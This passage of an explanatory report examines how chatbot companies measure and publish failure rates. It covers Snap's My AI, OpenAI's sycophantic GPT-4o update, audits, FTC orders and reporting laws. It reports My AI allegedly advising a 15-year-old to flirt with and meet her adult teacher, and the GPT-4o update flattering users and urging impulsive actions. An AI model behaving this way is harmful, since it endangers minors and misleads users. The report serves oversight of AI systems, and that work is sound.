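The FTC did not publish the complaint, so outsiders can't weigh its evidence. Three commissioners voted to announce the referral and two were absent. Ferguson (2025), one of the two absent, called the meeting "farcical" in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* and noted that the FTC normally keeps referrals secret until somebody files the complaint in court. No public lawsuit appears to have followed. The referral shows that a majority of the commissioners at the time thought the evidence strong enough to pass on, but it is not a finding that Snap broke the law.

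Utah went further and sued over several of Snapchat's features as well as the chatbot, filing the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) on 30 June 2025. According to News From The States, the state alleges that My AI advised a test account registered to a 15-year-old on how to flirt with her adult teacher and suggested asking him to meet outside school. Like the tests in 2023, this allegation doesn't show how often My AI wrote such responses.

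The state later made public much of the text it had first blacked out, including an allegation that senior engineering managers at Snap had called the release of My AI "reckless" because of insufficient testing, according to Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*. If they did, that is evidence about how much Snap knew before the release. The remark wouldn't contradict the 0.01 per cent, which Snap measured afterwards, but it would be a reason to look more closely at how Snap measured it.

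Snap responded that it has "no higher priority than the safety of Snapchatters" (KPCW, 2025). It also argues that Utah's suit circumvents earlier court decisions (KSL, *Utah sues Snapchat for 'deceptive,' addictive features, saying the app harms children*). Eleven days before Utah sued, Snap sued two state officials in federal court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). The Utah Attorney General still listed the state's case on its timeline of social media lawsuits in August 2026. Utah's claims about My AI remain allegations until a court rules.

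### A common failure that the measures missed

A company can miss a failure that affects its chatbot's everyday behaviour, as well as rare failures that are hard to count. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

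Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with other users'. The safety tests concentrated on direct harms by malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

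None of the tests that decided whether to release the update measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, so the flattering responses broke those rules, but no metric showed that they had become more common. OpenAI researchers were working on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The users' ratings could not fill the gap, because OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable response, and OpenAI thinks training on these ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. It then used the same kind of rating to judge the model, and a model that learns to please users will score well on that measure.

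OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release, from early usage, internal signals and user feedback. This is a reason to watch live traffic closely and to read complaints as well as calculate rates. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block future releases on its testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good.

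## Who can check a company's figures

When a company announces that its chatbot broke the rules in 0.01 per cent of responses, outsiders usually have to trust its counts of both rule-breaking responses and total responses. The company wrote the rules, stored the conversations, chose the grader and decided whether to publish the result. Auditors, regulators and lawmakers can reduce the company's control over this process, and they have done so more for social-media posts than for chatbots.

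### What the company decides

A company makes at least six decisions that affect the published rate. Each can mislead readers even if the company is honest, and each gives a less honest company a way to lower the rate while leaving the chatbot as it is:

| Decision | How an honest company can mislead | How a company can lower the rate on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | It lists forbidden subjects and overlooks dangerous advice in polite language | It reclassifies a common failure as merely discouraged |
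| Eligible conversations | It leaves out those its software can't process | It finds technical reasons to exclude the riskiest ones |
| Period | It measures just after launch, when the users are unusual | It measures every week and reports the best one |
| Grader | It trusts a grader that it tested only on short English conversations | It rewords the instructions so that only flagrant cases fail |
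| Publication | It reports once, for a launch, and then moves on to other work | It keeps bad results to itself |
| Revision | It improves its detector and compares the new figures with old ones | It changes the method whenever the rate starts to rise |

Several small adjustments can together greatly reduce the rate a company reports. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 0.1 per cent of responses. The company narrows its definition, which removes half of the failures. It excludes some risky conversations, which lowers the rate by a third, and picks a period when the rate was a quarter lower than usual. Its grader catches half of the remaining violations. The result is 0.0125 per cent (0.1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/2), which the company can round to 0.01. If a journalist asked about any one of these choices, the company could defend it.

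Minor eligibility rules can unintentionally exclude failures from a sample. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues included only conversations with at least three messages. If a user asked one question, got a harmful answer and left, the conversation had only two messages and was excluded.

The dates of the conversations can also affect the rate. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. In separate data from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, they found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the previous year, particularly after May. A study of one week in December 2024 might therefore have given a lower rate. The researchers don't know the cause, and a change in who sends feedback could explain the increase.

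A company can report a misleadingly low rate by choosing which months to publish, even if the chatbot never changes. Suppose it reviews 100,000 responses a month and the true rate of violations is always 0.01 per cent. It would find ten violations a month on average, but it has a better than even chance of finding five or fewer in at least one month of the year. If it published only that month, it would report at most half the true rate, even though it had drawn and graded the sample correctly.

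### What five publications disclosed

The next table shows which details five publications gave about failures in live conversations. "Tests only" means the company gave the detail for its test sets but not for live traffic.

| Detail | Snap, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Williams and colleagues (OpenAI), 2026 | Stamatis and colleagues (Slingshot), 2026 | Sharma and colleagues (Anthropic), 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
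| Sample size | No | Tests only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling method | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusions | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grader's accuracy | No | No | Claimed, without figures | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty | No | In words | Sampling error | Sampling and grading error | Sampling error |
| Severity | No | No | By category only | Case by case | Four-level scale |
| Absolute failure rates | Yes | Tests only | Yes | Yes | For potential harm |

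Snap published a rate but almost no information for judging it, while in 2025 OpenAI published such information but little about the rate itself. OpenAI's agreement rates for its clinicians are useful, but they don't show how often the automated grader was right.

The OpenAI paper of 2026 has a less obvious gap. Williams and colleagues write that they reused graders OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but they don't report how often those graders err. Their rate for disallowed sexual content, 110 per 100,000 responses, comes from roughly 770 cases, so its sampling error is about 7 per cent either way. If the grader missed a third of violations and raised no false alarms, the reported rate would be a third below the true rate, and the published error bars would not include that error.

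A "yes" in the table means only that the company disclosed the detail. Slingshot based its figure for its grader's sensitivity on six conversations, and Anthropic based its check on one person's ratings of 50 conversations. None of the publications includes the conversations themselves, so readers can't repeat the count. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their graders, so outsiders can see where they drew the line between moderate and severe and try the same instructions on public conversations.

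The three fuller accounts are research papers and the other two are posts for the general public, which probably explains part of the difference in detail. Even a short post could include a sample size and a link to the method.

These five are not typical of the industry. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored AI companies on openness and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The companies were especially secretive about how people used their models after release and with what effects. The 2025 index added new questions and companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies had become more secretive.

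### The audit of Meta's rates

The nearest precedent for an independent check comes from social media. In August 2020, Facebook promised an outside assessment of the figures in its Community Standards Enforcement Report, including prevalence. Sarang (2020), in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, later recorded that the company chose the accountancy firm EY (Ernst & Young) in May 2021 and published EY's findings in May 2022, 21 months after the promise. The findings covered only the last quarter of 2021.

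EY had far more access than any outside tester of a chatbot has had. Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that Meta gave the firm the data and documents it asked for and made dozens of employees available. EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned the people responsible. It assessed Meta's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent mistakes, against the framework Meta uses for its financial accounts.

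One control was to calculate every metric at least twice, once with the usual systems and once with separate software. Meta (2022) says that staff investigated any difference above 0.1 per cent before publication. A check like this should have caught the mistyped failure rate in OpenAI's replay study.

In an opinion at the front of Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY concluded that Meta had calculated the metrics correctly in all material respects and had suitable controls. EY stated that it gave no assurance about Meta's policies or how Meta identified and labelled violations, and no opinion on Meta's description of its methods. In that description, Meta acknowledges that the prevalence sample did not cover every language or every part of Facebook and Instagram, though it covered the parts that supplied more than 90 per cent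 of views.

So EY checked the arithmetic but not whether the labels were correct. Suppose a chatbot company reviewed a million responses, labelled 100 as violations and missed another 300. An auditor with EY's remit could confirm the published rate of 0.01 per cent, even though the true rate was 0.04 per cent.

The audited figures included a prevalence of 0.05 to 0.06 per cent for bullying and harassment on Instagram. US states later contrasted that range with the much higher share of users who reported bullying in Meta's own survey. EY could not have warned readers about that gap in its opinion, because Meta chose how to define bullying and decided to count views. EY did note that different acceptable ways of measuring can produce materially different results.

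#### Auditing a chatbot's labels

An auditor of a chatbot's failure rate would need to test the labels as well. Reading a random sample of responses is slow because violations are so rare, but the auditor could plant some. Suppose specialists write 200 conversations that clearly break the rules and mix them with real ones before the screener runs. If the company's screener, grader and reviewers together catch 120, their sensitivity is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 53 to 67. If all false alarms have been removed, a reported rate of 0.01 per cent then implies a true rate of about 0.017 per cent.

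The planted conversations would have to resemble real failures, but nobody knows what the undiscovered ones look like. The auditor could take examples from chat logs donated by users or from successful outside tests. The company also must not know which conversations are planted. Planting 200 violations is still feasible, whereas at a violation rate of 0.01 per cent, a random sample would need about two million responses to contain that many.

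### What the FTC asked for

Regulators, unlike journalists, can require companies to answer questions. On 11 September 2025 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. Such orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a particular case (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC asked, among other things, what steps the companies had taken to evaluate safety and protect children.

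The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains several detailed questions about measurement. It asks each company for:

- statistics on the prevalence of sexually themed responses, for all users and for each age group;
- the main metrics and thresholds it used to decide whether each version was ready for release;
- its methods for finding harm after release, such as classifiers, human review or complaints, and the qualifications of the people who used them;
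- monthly numbers of users in each age group, with the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of daily chat sessions per user.

Hardly any chatbot company has published the last of these. It would help the FTC estimate how many failures a 14-year-old who uses a chatbot heavily is likely to encounter, which an overall rate per response doesn't show.

The companies had 45 days to reply. An official had to swear to each report, and any company that could not answer fully had to explain why. The questions generally cover the period from January 2022, which includes My AI's launch and both of Snap's percentages. If Snap answered fully, the FTC may already know how the company arrived at 0.01 per cent.

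The public may never see each company's figures. The FTC says it will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, so a published study might give a range for the seven companies without naming the one with the highest rate. As of early October 2026, the agency does not appear to have released any findings from the orders.

A lawyer filed a freedom-of-information request in January 2026 for the FTC's communications with AI companies and its staff's assessments of the risks to children, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. He works for the firm that represented Megan Garcia, who had sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide.

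The FTC also confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. A spokesperson declined to give details (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), so it is not known whether the investigation covers failure rates.

### Reporting duties in law

California will require companion-chatbot companies to report some numbers, but not a failure rate. Under SB 243, as signed in October 2025, companies must report each year from 1 July 2027 how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

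A count of referrals records the times a safeguard worked. A company that reports 100,000 referrals may have missed another 1,000 cases where a user needed one, or another 400,000. The count would fall if the detector got worse or if fewer people used the chatbot. To make the count informative, a company would also have to estimate how many referrals it should have made but didn't, as Slingshot's audit tried to do.

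Lawsuits under SB 243 may reveal more. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) notes that the law lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. Plaintiffs can then ask for internal records, but a record of one user's conversations, like the flagged messages in the Raine case, doesn't show the rate for other users.

Other states may add their own rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork that would make compliance harder. She opposes age verification and blanket bans but favours transparency. A patchwork would also be bad for measurement. If one state required failures per conversation and another failures per user, each with its own definition of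 failure, readers could not compare the results even if a company complied with both.

In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires transparency reports from online platforms. Its strictest duties, including a yearly independent audit, apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. A chatbot company has those duties only if the Commission designates its service.

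The Act, which was meant to increase transparency, has already led Meta to reduce how often it reports voluntarily. Meta announced that from 2026 it would publish its enforcement reports, which include its prevalence figures, twice a year instead of quarterly, to fit the timetable for the reports that European law requires.

### The case against fuller disclosure

Conversations with chatbots contain some of the most private things people write, and Slingshot withheld its transcripts for this reason. Removing names is not always enough, because someone who knows the user may recognise the story. Even a table of counts can expose people if its categories are narrow enough. For example, a row for 13-year-olds with eating disorders in a small country might describe only one child.

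Companies can avoid most of this by publishing aggregate rates and merging any group with only a few cases. The records that good measurement requires are harder to avoid. A company has to link each user's conversations over time, and keep those links, to report how many people encountered a failure or to notice that one user's messages are getting more desperate. Someone who wants a chatbot company to know as little as possible about its users may reasonably prefer a cruder rate.

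An auditor can also work inside the company's systems and take away only the counts. Sharma and colleagues show that much of the reading can be automated. They had language models grade the conversations and summarize common patterns, and they say that nobody viewed users' data without permission. An outside auditor could run its own grader in the same way. People would still have to read some conversations to check the grader, and if they read only conversations from users who had agreed to this, the check might not hold for everyone else.

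#### Helping people evade the filters

Details about a company's safeguards can help people get forbidden answers. If a company announced that its screener missed most violations in a particular language, some users would quickly switch to that language. Knowing the exact wording of a filter would also help them.

The risk of helping people evade safeguards is a good reason to keep the filter secret but a weak reason to withhold the sample size. Nobody can evade a safeguard by learning that the company reviewed 700,000 responses, or that its grader catches 80 per cent of violations overall. The company can give dangerous details, such as results for each language, to an auditor immediately and publish them after fixing the weaknesses they reveal.

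#### Punishing companies that look harder

The hardest problem is that a company may suffer for measuring well. OpenAI's count for GPT-5.4 was at least 11 times as high as Snap's first figure for My AI, and a careless headline writer would conclude that OpenAI had the more dangerous chatbot. The states later used Meta's survey of Instagram users as evidence against the company, comparing the results with its low prevalence figures. They could not have done so if Meta had never run the survey. A lawyer could therefore advise a chatbot company against collecting such figures.

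Publishing the grader's sensitivity would remove part of this penalty. Suppose two chatbots each break the rules in 0.05 per cent of responses. One company catches 90 per cent of the violations and reports a rate of 0.045 per cent, while the other catches 20 per cent and reports 0.01 per cent. Dividing each rate by its sensitivity gives 0.05 per cent for both, again assuming that reviewers have removed the false alarms. Readers who knew to ask for the sensitivity would then think worse of a company that withheld it than of one that published a mediocre figure.

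The company would still be measuring its own sensitivity. A rule requiring every company to use the same definitions and take the same planted tests would be fairer, because no company could gain by looking less carefully. Regulators could also agree not to penalise a company merely for discovering a failure, if it reported the failure and acted on it. This protection would have to be narrow, or companies would use it to avoid claims by people they had harmed.

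#### Committing to a method in advance

A company can make its own figures more believable by committing to some of its choices before it sees the results. Williams and colleagues preregistered their GPT-5.4 study and fixed its dates in advance, so OpenAI could not later choose the fortnight with the best results.

Companies could register ordinary failure rates in the same way, by filing the definition, the exclusions, the dates and the grader's instructions before they count anything. If a company then published no result, readers would know that it had planned a measurement. A company could still register a definition that was too narrow, but critics could object to it before the company had a favorable result to defend.

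#### Using public conversations as a cross-check

Outsiders can use public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, to check a company's figures without private data, though the estimates are rough. Williams and colleagues urge other AI companies to measure how well such collections predict their own rates in live use. WildChat may work unusually well for OpenAI's models because it consists of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT.

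If companies did this, outsiders could use the results to check later claims. Suppose a company's current chatbot fails 50 times per 100,000 responses on replayed public conversations and 20 times in live use, so the live rate is 0.4 times the replayed one. An outsider then tests the next model on the same conversations and finds 75 failures per 100,000, which suggests a live rate of about 30. If the company reports 5, it may have added a good filter, its users may have changed, or its grader may have become more lenient. The public estimates are too rough for a sixfold gap to prove anything, but it would justify an audit.
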